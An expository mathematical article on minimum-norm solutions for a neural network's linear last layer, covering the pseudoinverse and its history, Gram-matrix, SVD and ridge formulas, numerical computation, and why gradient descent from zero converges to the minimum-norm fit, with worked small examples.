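# Minimum-norm solutions for a neural network's last layer, and the bias of training toward small weights

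## The last layer as a set of linear equations

The minimum-norm solution of a set of linear equations is the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. It matters in machine learning because the last layer of most neural networks is linear and often has more adjustable weights than there are training examples. Many different settings of those weights then fit the training data perfectly but give different predictions on new data, so it matters which one a training method finds.

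A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as a photograph, is a list of numbers that passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. Every layer except, usually, the last then applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the weights so that the outputs on a set of examples come close to known answers, called targets.

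All layers of the network except the last form the backbone, and the numbers that the backbone produces for an input are that input's features. The last layer multiplies the features by weights and adds up the products. *Brownian Heads for Deep ReLU Representations* (Mohammadigohari and Mücke, 2026) describes modern architectures in general this way, as a representation map followed by a comparatively simple prediction head.

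Fitting a whole neural network is hard, but fitting only its last layer is easy because the output is linear in that layer's weights. Galashov, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Last Layer Optimization*, illustrate this with a network of only two weights, f(x) = W·ReLU(θx), where θ is the backbone and W the last layer. If x = 3 and θ is positive, the output is 3θW. When both weights are unknown, this is a product of unknowns, and doubling both weights quadruples it. If θ is fixed at 2, the feature is 6 and the output is 6W, which is linear in W. In a network of any size, once the features are fixed, each output is a sum of last-layer weights multiplied by known numbers.

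Engineers often keep the features fixed. They take a trained network, remove its output layer, run every image through the remaining layers (the backbone) once, save the results, and train only a small new head on them. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2026) follows this practice. In ordinary training, the backbone and the last layer change together, so the linear problem describes the best last layer only for the features at that moment.

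### Equations and unknowns

Let there be n examples, d features and k outputs. The feature matrix Φ has n rows and d columns, and row i holds the features of example i. The weight matrix W has d rows and k columns, one column for each output. The targets fill an n-by-k matrix Y. Multiplying Φ by W gives every output on every example at once, and the last layer fits the data perfectly when

ΦW = Y.

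A constant term needs no separate treatment, since a column of ones in Φ supplies it. (Galashov and colleagues write everything transposed, with examples as columns. Nothing turns on this.)

The squared loss is the sum, over all examples and outputs, of the squared difference between output and target. It is zero exactly when ΦW = Y. This is the standard loss for regression, the prediction of quantities. People usually train classifiers with cross-entropy, which penalises a network for assigning low probability to the right class, and under cross-entropy the last layer is no longer a linear system. Classifiers can also be trained with squared loss, by setting the target to 1 for the right class and 0 for the others and taking the class with the largest output as the prediction. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, trained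 several major architectures both ways. Squared loss gave better results in most of their language and speech experiments, while cross-entropy seemed to have a slight edge on images. The linear analysis can therefore apply to classifiers, but only to those trained with squared loss.

Each column of W affects only its own output, so the matrix equation separates into k problems that share the same Φ, each with n equations and d unknowns. Whether n or d is larger affects how many solutions each problem has.

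When there are more examples than features, the equations outnumber the unknowns, and no W satisfies them all unless the targets happen to be an exact linear function of the features. The squared loss still has a minimum, and if no feature is a weighted sum of the others, exactly one W attains it. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted a probe, a linear map from a network's internal activations to some quantity of interest, which is the last-layer problem with activations in place of features. Their probe predicted a person's year of birth from 4,096 activations inside the language model Llama-2-7B, and they used 8,000 examples so that the best fit would be unique.

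If n = d and the rows of Φ are independent (no example's features are a weighted sum of the other examples' features), exactly one W fits the training targets perfectly. Researchers call n = d the interpolation threshold, where interpolation means fitting every training target perfectly, including any noise.

With fewer examples than features, the system is underdetermined. If the rows of Φ are linearly independent, infinitely many solutions fit the targets exactly, whatever the targets are. Boyd (2012), in the Stanford lecture notes *Least-norm solutions of underdetermined equations*, describes all of them as any one solution plus any vector z for which Φz = 0. Adding z does not change the output on any training example. The vectors z form the null space of Φ, which has d − n dimensions, so each output has d − n free directions and W as a whole has k(d − n). Boyd also notes that one can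 choose z to meet some further requirement.

With the same backbone, the equations can leave some weight directions free or none, depending on the number of examples. Suppose the backbone produces 512 features. With 1,000 examples, 512 of which have linearly independent feature vectors, no direction is free. With 500 independent examples, 12 directions are free per output. Many training methods process a small batch of examples at a time, and a batch of 64 independent examples would leave 448 free.

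The number of free directions is d minus the number of independent rows, so two photographs with identical features and the same target count as one equation. If their targets differ, no W fits both.

### Two examples, three features

A case small enough to do by hand shows the problem. Let Φ have the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with targets 4 and 5. There is one output, so W is a single column of three weights, and ΦW = Y reads

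w₁ + w₃ = 4

w₂ + w₃ = 5.

With three unknowns and two equations, there is one free direction. The weights (1 + t, 2 + t, 3 − t) fit for every number t, because t cancels in both (1 + t) + (3 − t) = 4 and (2 + t) + (3 − t) = 5. For example, (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 2) and (11, 12, −7) all fit. Raising t by one adds (1, 1, −1) to the weights, and that vector produces zero on both examples. A figure in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) shows a system of the same shape, in which the exact fits form a straight line through the three-dimensional space of weights.

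Every point on that line has zero training error, which is the average squared difference between output and target on the examples used for fitting. The goal is a low test error, the same average on examples not used for fitting. For a new input with features (1, 0, 0), the prediction is 1 + t, which is 1 when t = 0 and 11 when t = 10. If the right answer is 1.5, the squared errors are 0.25 and 90.25 respectively, but the two training examples give no reason to prefer either value of t.

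For some new inputs, all the solutions give the same prediction. The input (1, 1, 2), for example, is the sum of the two training rows, so its prediction is 4 + 5 = 9 for every value of t. The same is true of every weighted combination of the training rows, and these combinations make up the row space. Predictions differ only for inputs that lie at least partly outside the row space, such as (1, 0, 0). With 512 features and 500 examples, almost any new image will lie at least partly outside it.

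Most networks get their weights from gradient descent, which starts from some initial W and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each step replaces W with W − η∇L(W), where the gradient ∇L(W) contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and the learning rate η scales the step. In the small example, the loss is zero all along the line, so the steps shrink to nothing as the weights approach it, and the point they approach determines t. Variants of gradient descent, known as optimisers, can approach a different point on the line. *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (2020) emphasises that methods reaching zero training loss can arrive at solutions that perform very differently on new data.

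### Why prefer small weights

Since the data leave t open, the choice has to come from somewhere else, and the usual proposal is size. The Frobenius norm of a matrix, ‖W‖_F, is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. For the single column of the example it is the ordinary length of a vector, and its square is

(1 + t)² + (2 + t)² + (3 − t)² = 14 + 3t².

The smallest exact fit is therefore at t = 0, where the weights are (1, 2, 3) and the norm is about 3.7. At t = 10 the norm is about 17.7. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) describes choosing the smallest interpolating solution as a common selection rule, and *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021) treats it as the natural starting point for studying exact fits because it is simple to compute.

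Besides convenience, stability is a reason to prefer small weights. If the features of an input change by a small vector δ, the output changes by at most ‖W‖_F times the length of δ, so small weights guarantee that a small change in the features changes the output little. In the example, adding (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) to any input's features shifts the prediction by 0.3t, which is 0 for the weights (1, 2, 3) and 3 for (11, 12, −7). If we assume that similar inputs should have similar answers, the smaller weights seem safer.

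It is only a guess, and it depends on how the backbone scales its features. If we multiply the third feature by ten, the rows become (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), and the last layer can make the same predictions as before with a third weight one tenth the size. That weight now contributes very little to the norm, so the smallest exact fit moves to t ≈ −1.48, and the prediction for (1, 0, 0) drops from 1 to about −0.48. The two examples give no reason to prefer either prediction.

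Large weights can make predictions on new data worse even when the best fit is unique. Emneby and colleagues refitted their birth-year probe on 80 per cent of the examples and tested it on the rest. They had scaled the target to have variance one, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. The plain least-squares probe had an error of 0.05 on the training examples and 0.38 on the held-out ones. They also fitted a probe by ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the squared norm of the weights to the squared loss. Its error was 0.27 on the training examples and 0.28 on the held-out ones.

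Their explanation relies on directions in which the activations hardly vary. Least squares gives such a direction (strictly, a principal component of the activations) a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its variance. In a finite sample that covariance is never quite zero, even for a direction unrelated to the target. Its typical size is σ_v σ_f/√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations along the direction and of the target. Dividing by σ_v² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ_v√n), which grows without limit as σ_v approaches zero. With 6,400 examples and σ_f = 1, an irrelevant direction with σ_v = 1 gets a weight of roughly 0.01, and one with σ_v = 0.01 gets a weight of more than 1. Ridge regression adds λ/n to the divisor, which keeps these weights small.

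The same paper reports the opposite result for a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state random process, where the least-squares probe had a held-out error of 0.00043 and the ridge probe 0.0049, more than ten times as much. Emneby and colleagues chose λ based on how faithfully a change along the probe's direction would steer the network's output, so neither comparison shows the best that a penalty could do for prediction. Still, the two results are a reason not to equate small weights with good predictions.

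With one free direction, we could find the smallest exact fit by minimizing a sum of three squares. With 12 or 448 free directions, we need a formula and the conditions under which it works. Gradient descent on the plain squared loss has no penalty on size, so it isn't obvious that it ends near the smallest fit. It also isn't obvious that the smallest fit predicts best, since the right answer for (1, 0, 0) might have been 11.

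## The closed-form solution and when its inverse exists, 1920 to 1956

If the feature matrix Φ were square and invertible, the solution to ΦW = Y would be W = Φ⁻¹Y, where the inverse Φ⁻¹ undoes multiplication by Φ. But only square matrices have inverses, and a feature matrix with 500 examples and 512 features is not square. Every matrix has a pseudoinverse, written Φ⁺ for Φ, and whenever an exact fit exists, Φ⁺Y is the one with the smallest Frobenius norm. Three people arrived at the pseudoinverse in different ways over 35 years.

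Eliakim Hastings Moore, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, presented the pseudoinverse to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in April 1920. In today's notation, he proved that every matrix Φ has exactly one "reciprocal" Φ⁺ with three properties: its columns are combinations of the rows of Φ, its rows are combinations of the columns of Φ, and ΦΦ⁺Φ = Φ. Hardly anyone noticed the result, which Ben-Israel, in *The Moore of the Moore–Penrose Inverse* (2002), blames on notation that only very dedicated readers could follow. He adds that Moore considered only equations that have an exact solution.

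The geodesist Arne Bjerhammar arrived at the same matrix in 1951. Geodesists take more measurements than they strictly need, and because the measurements never quite agree, they have to find the positions that fit them best. According to Ben-Israel and Greville's *Generalized Inverses* (2003), Bjerhammar recognised that Moore's matrix solves this least-squares problem.

Roger Penrose, then a student at Cambridge, gave the definition that most textbooks now use. In *A Generalized Inverse for Matrices* (1955), he proved that for any Φ exactly one matrix X, now written Φ⁺, satisfies four conditions: ΦXΦ = Φ, XΦX = X, and both ΦX and XΦ are symmetric. In *On best approximate solutions of linear matrix equations* (1956), he proved that Φ⁺Y has the smallest Frobenius norm among all W that minimize the squared error, which is the property that matters for a last layer.

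### Two derivations

When the rows of Φ are linearly independent, the pseudoinverse has an explicit formula, and the minimum-norm solution is

W = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹Y.

Here Φᵀ is the transpose of Φ, the same table with rows and columns swapped. The Gram matrix ΦΦᵀ is an n-by-n table whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the feature vectors of examples i and j.

Take a single output first, with weights w and targets y. The task is to minimise ‖w‖² subject to Φw = y. Lagrange's method attaches an unknown number, called a multiplier, to each equation, and looks for a point where a combined function has zero slope in every direction. With the multipliers collected in a vector a, and a factor of one half for convenience, the function is

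½‖w‖² − aᵀ(Φw − y).

Its gradient with respect to w is w − Φᵀa, which is zero when w = Φᵀa. So the weights must be a linear combination of the training examples' feature vectors, with the multipliers as coefficients. Substituting this into Φw = y gives ΦΦᵀa = y, which is n equations in n unknowns. If the Gram matrix has an inverse, then a = (ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y, and substituting this into w = Φᵀa gives the formula above.

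In the small example, the rows are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and the targets are 4 and 5. Each row has inner product 2 with itself and 1 with the other, so the Gram matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the equations for the multipliers are

2a₁ + a₂ = 4

a₁ + 2a₂ = 5.

Their solution is a = (1, 2). The weights are then 1·(1, 0, 1) + 2·(0, 1, 1) = (1, 2, 3), as found earlier by minimising 14 + 3t². Each multiplier is also the rate at which half the squared norm changes as its target increases. Raising the first target from 4 to 4.1 adds about 0.1 to half the squared norm, and raising the second by the same amount adds about 0.2.

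A point with zero slope is only a candidate for the minimum, and Lagrange's method by itself does not rule out a tie. Splitting the weights into two parts settles both matters, and this is how Ben-Israel and Greville prove uniqueness. Any weight vector w is the sum of a part r in the row space and a part z in the null space. The two parts are perpendicular, because Φz = 0 means precisely that z has inner product zero with every row. By Pythagoras,

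‖w‖² = ‖r‖² + ‖z‖².

If two weight vectors both fit the data exactly, their difference produces zero on every example, so it lies in the null space. The difference between their row-space parts therefore lies in both the null space and the row space. These spaces are perpendicular, so the only vector in both is zero. All exact fits thus have the same row-space part r and differ only in their null-space part z, and the fit with z = 0 is shorter than all the others. Since r lies in the row space, it equals Φᵀa for some a, and the formula follows as before.

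In the example, the two parts of (1 + t, 2 + t, 3 − t) are (1, 2, 3) and t(1, 1, −1), which is why its squared norm is 14 + 3t².

The split also shows how choosing small weights affects predictions. The prediction for a new input x is the sum of the multipliers, each times the inner product of x with that training example, so any component of x perpendicular to all the training examples contributes nothing. For example, the input (1, 0, 0) is two thirds of the first row, minus one third of the second, plus one third of (1, 1, −1). The training data fix the first two contributions at 8/3 and −5/3. They don't determine the third, which the minimum-norm solution sets to zero, so the prediction is 1. If the right answer were 11, the error of 10 would come entirely from the third term, which is perpendicular to both training examples.

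The squared Frobenius norm of W is the sum of the squared lengths of its columns, so we can still minimise the length of each output's column separately, using the same Gram matrix for all k. If the example had a second output with targets 3 and 3, its multipliers would be (1, 1) and its weights (1, 1, 2), whatever the first output's targets were.

### When the Gram matrix has an inverse

The Gram matrix ΦΦᵀ is invertible exactly when the rows of Φ are linearly independent. If ΦΦᵀa = 0 for some vector a, then ‖Φᵀa‖² = aᵀΦΦᵀa = 0, so Φᵀa = 0. Φᵀa is the sum of the rows weighted by the entries of a, so if the rows are independent, a must be zero. A square matrix that maps only the zero vector to zero is invertible. Conversely, if the rows are dependent, then Φᵀa = 0 for some nonzero a, so ΦΦᵀa = 0 and the Gram matrix has no inverse.

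A d-dimensional space contains at most d linearly independent vectors, so the inverse exists only if n ≤ d. This condition does not guarantee an inverse, however. Adding the input (1, 1, 2), the sum of the two training rows, to the small example as a third row gives n = d = 3, but the Gram matrix is singular (it has no inverse). All weights that fit the first two rows exactly predict 9 for this input, so a third target of 9 doesn't change which weights fit, and no weights fit all three rows if the target is 10.

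Repeated and nearly repeated examples in real data cause the same problem. In the table, the first example always has features (1, 0, 1) and target 4, while the second example changes.

| Second example | Its target | Gram matrix | Minimum-norm weights | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) | 5 | invertible | (1, 2, 3) | 3.7 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 4 | singular | (2, 0, 2) | 2.8 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 5 | singular | (2.25, 0, 2.25), which predicts 4.5 for both | 3.2 |
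| (1, 0.01, 1) | 4 | invertible | (2, 0, 2) | 2.8 |
| (1, 0.01, 1) | 5 | invertible | (2, 100, 2) | 100 |

An exact duplicate with the same target is harmless, although the formula fails because the Gram matrix has no inverse. When the duplicate has a different target, the best compromise is to predict the average of the two targets. The danger is in the last row, where the inverse exists and the fit is exact, but turning a difference of 0.01 between two inputs into a difference of 1 between their outputs takes a weight of 100. Two photographs of the same object with conflicting labels would have the same effect on a last layer.

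A backbone's nonlinear layers can make the rows independent even when the raw inputs are not. Becchetti, Russo and Skorupinski (2026), in *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements*, worked out how many features this takes for the simplest backbone, one layer with random, untrained weights. If the angle between any two of the n inputs is between θ and π − θ, about n/θ features are enough, with high probability, for ReLU and several other nonlinear functions, however many dimensions the inputs have. The proof adds the features one at a time. While the rows are still dependent, each new feature has a probability of at least θ/4π of raising the rank, the number of independent rows, and the rank has to rise only n times.

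The condition on the angles rules out inputs that point in the same direction. In a ReLU layer without constant terms, each feature of the input 2x is exactly twice the corresponding feature of x, so their two rows are linearly dependent no matter how many features there are.

Independence also does not prevent large weights, as the last row of the table shows. For that the size of the Gram matrix's smallest eigenvalue matters. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves alone.) Becchetti and colleagues use the bound

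‖w‖ ≤ ‖y‖ / √(smallest eigenvalue of ΦΦᵀ).

In the last row of the table, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.00005 and the bound is about 906, but the actual norm is 100. The norm reaches the bound only when the target vector lies entirely along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, and (4, 5) lies mostly in another direction. For ReLU features, their guarantee that the smallest eigenvalue stays near its infinite-width value needs a width that grows like n/θ³ (ignoring logarithms), compared with n/θ for independence alone. The guarantees apply to random layers and do not extend to trained backbones.

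Many textbooks give a different formula for least squares, W = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀY. Each entry of the d-by-d matrix ΦᵀΦ is a sum over examples, whereas each entry of the Gram matrix is a sum over features. *What Is the Pseudoinverse of a Matrix?* (Higham, 2023) lists both expressions as the full-rank cases of Φ⁺. The textbook formula requires Φ to have independent columns, and so at least as many examples as features. With fewer examples, ΦᵀΦ is always singular, because it sends the nonzero vectors in the null space of Φ to zero. In the example, ΦᵀΦ has rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), and multiplying it by (1, 1, −1) gives zero. When n = d and the rows of Φ are independent, both formulas work and reduce to Φ⁻¹Y.

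### Whether W itself has an inverse

One might also ask whether the weight matrix W is invertible, since an inverse would recover the features from the outputs. W is square when there are as many outputs as features (k = d), but if n is smaller than d, the minimum-norm W has no inverse. Each of its columns is a combination of the n training rows, so its rank is at most n, and an invertible d-by-d matrix must have rank d.

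If the small example has three outputs, with targets (4, 5), (3, 3) and (1, −1), the minimum-norm weights are the columns (1, 2, 3), (1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0), so W has rows (1, 1, 1), (2, 1, −1) and (3, 2, 0). The first two rows add up to the third, so W is singular. Two inputs that differ by a multiple of (1, 1, −1) get the same three outputs, so the input cannot be recovered from the outputs.

This results from choosing the smallest weights, not from fitting the data. If we add (1, 1, −1) to the third column, it becomes (2, 0, −1). The new matrix still fits every target exactly, and its determinant is 3, so it has an inverse.

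### One formula for every case

The formula with the Gram inverse fails when Φ has duplicate rows, and the textbook formula fails when n < d. The singular value decomposition gives an expression that works for every Φ. It writes Φ as a product UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors in the n-dimensional space of targets, the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors in the d-dimensional space of weights, and Σ is zero except for non-negative numbers σ₁, σ₂, … on its diagonal, called the singular values. Multiplying by Φ takes the component of the weights along the i-th column of V, scales it by σᵢ, and places it along the i-th column of U. The pseudoinverse takes the component of the targets along the i-th column of U, divides it by σᵢ, and places it along the i-th column of V. If σᵢ is zero, it sets that component of the weights to zero.

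Desoer and Whalen (1963), in *A Note on Pseudoinverses*, used the same idea to define Φ⁺ without matrices. It undoes Φ on the row space and sends to zero every target vector perpendicular to all of Φ's possible outputs.

In the example, the singular values are √3 and 1, the square roots of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues, 3 and 1. The targets (4, 5) equal 4.5·(1, 1) − 0.5·(1, −1). Dividing each component by its singular value and replacing its left singular vector with the matching right singular vector gives 1.5·(1, 1, 2) − 0.5·(1, −1, 0), which is (1, 2, 3) again.

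The same decomposition gives the error that remains when no exact fit exists. The matrix ΦΦ⁺ projects the targets onto the outputs the last layer can produce, so the smallest possible squared loss is ‖Y − ΦΦ⁺Y‖², the squared norm of the part of the targets that the features cannot fit. Chen and Muñoz Ewald (2023), in *Geometric Structure of Shallow Neural Networks and Constructive L^2 Cost Minimization*, use this step to remove the output layer from the training problem of a network with one hidden layer.

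Penrose had already noticed in 1955 that Φ⁺ changes smoothly with Φ as long as the rank stays the same, and jumps when the rank changes. If ε replaces the 0.01 in the last row of the table, the weights are (2, 1/ε, 2), and the middle one grows without limit as ε shrinks toward 0. At ε = 0 the two rows of Φ coincide, the rank drops from two to one, and the weights become (2.25, 0, 2.25). With noisy features, small singular values tend to appear when n is close to d, and test error peaks there.

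### Ridge regression and its limit

Ridge regression, with its penalty of λ‖W‖², removes the jump. For any positive λ its solution is

W = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ΦᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This inverse always exists, because adding λI raises every eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ by λ and none of them was negative. The solution also has a version with the n-by-n matrix. Multiplying out shows that

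(ΦᵀΦ + λI)Φᵀ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI),

since both sides equal ΦᵀΦΦᵀ + λΦᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of each bracket, one from the left and one from the right, gives

(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

So W = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y, which is the minimum-norm formula with λ added to the diagonal of the Gram matrix. At λ = 1, the example has multipliers (0.875, 1.375) and weights (0.875, 1.375, 2.25), and the predictions are 3.125 and 3.625 instead of the targets 4 and 5. At λ = 0.01, the weights are about (1.00, 1.99, 2.99).

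As λ goes to zero, the ridge solution converges to Φ⁺Y, even with duplicates and conflicting labels. Ben-Israel and Greville describe finding the minimum-norm solution as two problems in sequence, first minimizing the error and then minimizing the weights, and ridge regression as a single problem that replaces both. They also prove that the norm of the ridge solution falls as λ rises.

How small λ must be for the ridge matrix to be close to Φ⁺ depends on the smallest positive singular value σ. Ben-Israel and Greville quote a bound of λ/σ³ on the gap between the two matrices, measured by the most it can stretch a unit vector. In the original example σ is 1, so λ = 0.01 guarantees a gap of at most 0.01. For the near-duplicates in the table σ is about 0.007, and the same guarantee needs λ below about 0.000000004. In such a case a modest λ may be preferable to the limit, since it keeps the weights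 small by giving up the exact fit.

### Computing it

The two forms of the ridge solution give the same weights but need very different amounts of computation. With n examples and d features, forming the Gram matrix takes about n²d multiplications and solving with it takes about n³/3. The same steps in the d-by-d form take about nd² and d³/3. For a batch of 64 examples with 512 features, the Gram form needs about 2 million multiplications and the d-by-d form about 62 million. With 4,096 features, the d-by-d form needs about 1,400 times as many as the Gram form. With a million examples and 512 features, the d-by-d form needs far fewer, and the Gram matrix, with a trillion entries, would not fit in an ordinary computer's memory.

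Computers store each number with a fixed number of digits, and rounding can make a nearly singular Gram matrix singular, leaving it without an inverse. Ben-Israel and Greville give a case that, transposed to fit the notation here, has two examples with features (1, ε, 0) and (1, 0, ε). The Gram matrix has 1 + ε² on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Standard single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so if ε is below about 0.00024, the computer rounds 1 + ε² to 1. The stored matrix is then all ones, which is singular, although the features stored in the same precision still differ. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural-network training that keeps 8 binary digits, this happens for any ε below 1/16.

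This happens because the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are the squares of the singular values of Φ. The condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, measures how much errors in the data can grow in the solution. For the near-duplicates in the table, it is about 280 for Φ and about 80,000 for the Gram matrix. As a rule of thumb, solving through the Gram matrix would lose up to five of the roughly seven decimal digits in single precision.

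For this reason, numerical analysts avoid forming either product when accuracy matters. One can instead factorise Φᵀ into QR, where Q has perpendicular unit columns and R is zero below its diagonal. The minimum-norm solution is then W = QZ, where RᵀZ = Y, and the zeros in R allow that system to be solved one equation at a time. In the example, this amounts to fitting the two training examples in turn. The smallest weights that fit the first are (2, 0, 2), which predict 2 for the second. The correction must add 3 to the second prediction without changing the first, so it must be perpendicular to (1, 0, 1). The smallest such correction is (−1, 2, 1), and adding it gives the minimum-norm solution (1, 2, 3).

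Solving ΦΦᵀA = Y for the multipliers A and then multiplying by Φᵀ gives the minimum-norm solution without inverting the Gram matrix ΦΦᵀ. This takes less work than computing the inverse and is usually more accurate. Higham likewise notes that people seldom need to compute the pseudoinverse explicitly.

When the rows may be dependent, software uses singular values instead and has to decide which of them count as zero. Rounding turns an exact zero into a tiny number, and dividing by it would produce huge, meaningless weights. Library routines such as MATLAB's pinv therefore discard singular values below a cut-off, by default the largest singular value times the larger dimension of the matrix times the relative rounding error. A higher cut-off also discards directions that are real but weak. For the near-duplicates with targets 4 and 5, a cut-off of 0.01 gives weights of about (2.25, 0.01, 2.25)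 instead of (2, 100, 2), and both predictions return to about 4.5. Ridge regression has a similar but gradual effect, multiplying the component along each singular direction by σ²/(σ² + λ).

Recent work on speed has focused on problems with many more examples than features. Randomised solvers, which first compress the examples into a much smaller set of random mixtures, are asymptotically faster there than any known deterministic method, but a 2024 analysis raised doubts about their accuracy in floating point. Epperly (2025), in *Make the Most of What You Have*, resolved these doubts with fast randomised solvers that are backward stable. This means that the computed answer is the exact answer to a problem that differs from the given one only by about the rounding error.

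Other methods need no factorisation. Higham describes an iteration that starts from a small multiple of Φᵀ and repeatedly replaces the current estimate X with 2X − XΦX. It uses only matrix multiplication and subtraction, and it converges to Φ⁺. Convergence is slow at first when the condition number is large, taking about 16 rounds for the near-duplicates before it speeds up. Gradient descent on the squared loss also avoids factorisation, and it reaches the same minimum-norm solution when it starts from zero weights.

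## Why gradient descent reaches the same solution, 1951 to 2018

Gradient descent on a linear system is older than its use in machine learning. Louis Landweber wanted to calculate how air and water flow around long bodies such as airships and torpedoes. One method is to replace the body with imaginary sources and sinks along its axis and solve for the strengths that would produce the same flow. The strengths satisfy a linear system like ΦW = Y, but with infinitely many equations and unknowns. In 1928 an engineer named Weinig tried to solve it by repeated correction, but his approximations diverged. Landweber (1951), in *An Iteration Formula for Fredholm Integral Equations of the First Kind*, gave a correction rule that converges.

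For a finite system with one output, his rule is

w ← w + Φᵀ(y − Φw),

where the arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old weights. The vector y − Φw holds the error on each example, and multiplying it by Φᵀ adds up the examples' feature vectors, each times its error. Gradient descent on half the squared loss makes the same update, scaled by the learning rate η:

w ← w + ηΦᵀ(y − Φw).

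(Halving the loss cancels the factor of 2 from differentiating a square.) Landweber did not use η, but he allowed for rescaling the equations, which has the same effect.

Landweber's 1951 theorems cover the convergence of his iteration but not the size of the solution. Kammerer and Nashed (1971), in *Iterative Methods for Best Approximate Solutions of Linear Integral Equations*, proved that the iteration reaches the minimum-norm solution when it starts from zero, and they credit Bialy with a narrower version from 1959.

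The same fact came up in machine learning when *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) addressed a different question, what distinguishes one exact fit of a linear model from another. Researchers often judge a neural network's solutions by the curvature of the loss around them, but a linear model's squared loss has the same curvature at every exact fit. The paper therefore examined the training method.

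### The row-space argument

If all weights start at zero, they stay in the row space of Φ, because every update adds a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors. If the updates converge, their limit is also in the row space, because a subspace contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its points. Only one exact fit lies in the row space, and it has the smallest norm because every other exact fit adds a null-space part to it. So if gradient descent from zero converges to an exact fit, that fit is Φ⁺Y.

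These are the updates for the small example, with features (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), targets 4 and 5, and a learning rate of 0.5.

| Updates | Weights | Errors on the two examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 4, 5 |
| 1 | (2, 2.5, 4.5) | −2.5, −2 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1.5, 2.25) | 1, 1.25 |
| 3 | (1.25, 2.125, 3.375) | −0.625, −0.5 |
| limit | (1, 2, 3) | 0, 0 |

In every row of the table, the third weight is the sum of the other two, so the weights lie in the row space, which consists of the vectors a₁(1, 0, 1) + a₂(0, 1, 1) = (a₁, a₂, a₁ + a₂). The exact fits are (1 + t, 2 + t, 3 − t), and they lie in the row space only if 3 − t = 3 + 2t, which gives t = 0.

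The argument also holds when each step uses only a batch of the examples, because the gradient from a batch is a weighted sum of that batch's feature vectors, which are rows of Φ. With one example at a time and the same learning rate, the weights go from zero to (2, 0, 2), then to (2, 1.5, 3.5), (1.25, 1.5, 2.75) and (1.25, 1.875, 3.125). The path is different, but the third weight is still the sum of the other two, and the limit is again (1, 2, 3).

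Training on batches also affects whether the weights converge. At an exact fit the error on every example is zero, so every batch's gradient is zero and the weights stop moving. When there are more examples than features and no exact fit exists, individual batches still have nonzero gradients even at the weights that minimise the total error, so the weights keep moving. *Fit without fear* (2021) concludes that gradient descent on batches converges at a fixed learning rate in the first, overparameterised case but not in the second.

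*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the argument to momentum and to other losses. Momentum adds part of the previous step to the current one. The argument still holds if the weights start at zero, because a sum of steps in the row space is also in the row space. It also holds for any loss that reaches its minimum at a finite prediction, such as the Huber loss, which penalises large errors less than the squared loss does. The loss changes the coefficients in the weighted sum but not the vectors. The result does not cover cross-entropy, because no finite prediction minimises it. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, its weights grow without limit under such a loss, and only their direction converges.

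According to *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023), the faster methods conjugate gradient and BFGS also converge to the minimum-norm solution. The optimiser Adam rescales the gradient separately for each weight, which can take the weights out of the row space, so Adam generally reaches a different exact fit. The optimiser Muon only recombines the columns of the gradient matrix, so weights that start at zero stay in the row space.

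### How large the steps can be, and how fast training goes

The row-space argument says where gradient descent ends if it converges. The singular value decomposition shows when it converges and how fast. Take one singular direction of Φ, with singular value σ, and let s be the component of the weights along it and s* the component of the minimum-norm solution. The gap s* − s causes an error of σ(s* − s) in the outputs. Multiplying by Φᵀ scales this by σ once more, so an update changes s by ησ²(s* − s), and the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − ησ². From a zero start, after t updates, gradient descent has learned a share

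1 − (1 − ησ²)ᵗ

of the component s*. Landweber derived the same factor for η = 1.

The gap shrinks only if 1 − ησ² lies between −1 and 1. This has to be true of every direction with a nonzero singular value, so the condition is

0 < η < 2/σ²_max,

where σ_max is the largest singular value. In the small example σ²_max is 3, so the learning rate must be below 2/3. At 0.7 the factor is −1.1, and the error along that direction grows by 10 per cent with each update. If the loss is an average over the n examples, as in most software, the limit is n times as high. Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, work through the proof in these terms, but they state the limit as 1/σ_max, which guarantees convergence only when σ_max is at most 2.

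The limit on the learning rate depends on the data, so a rate that works on one data set can fail on another. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) derives a scaling law for the probability that gradient descent with a fixed learning rate becomes unstable when most input coordinates are zero most of the time.

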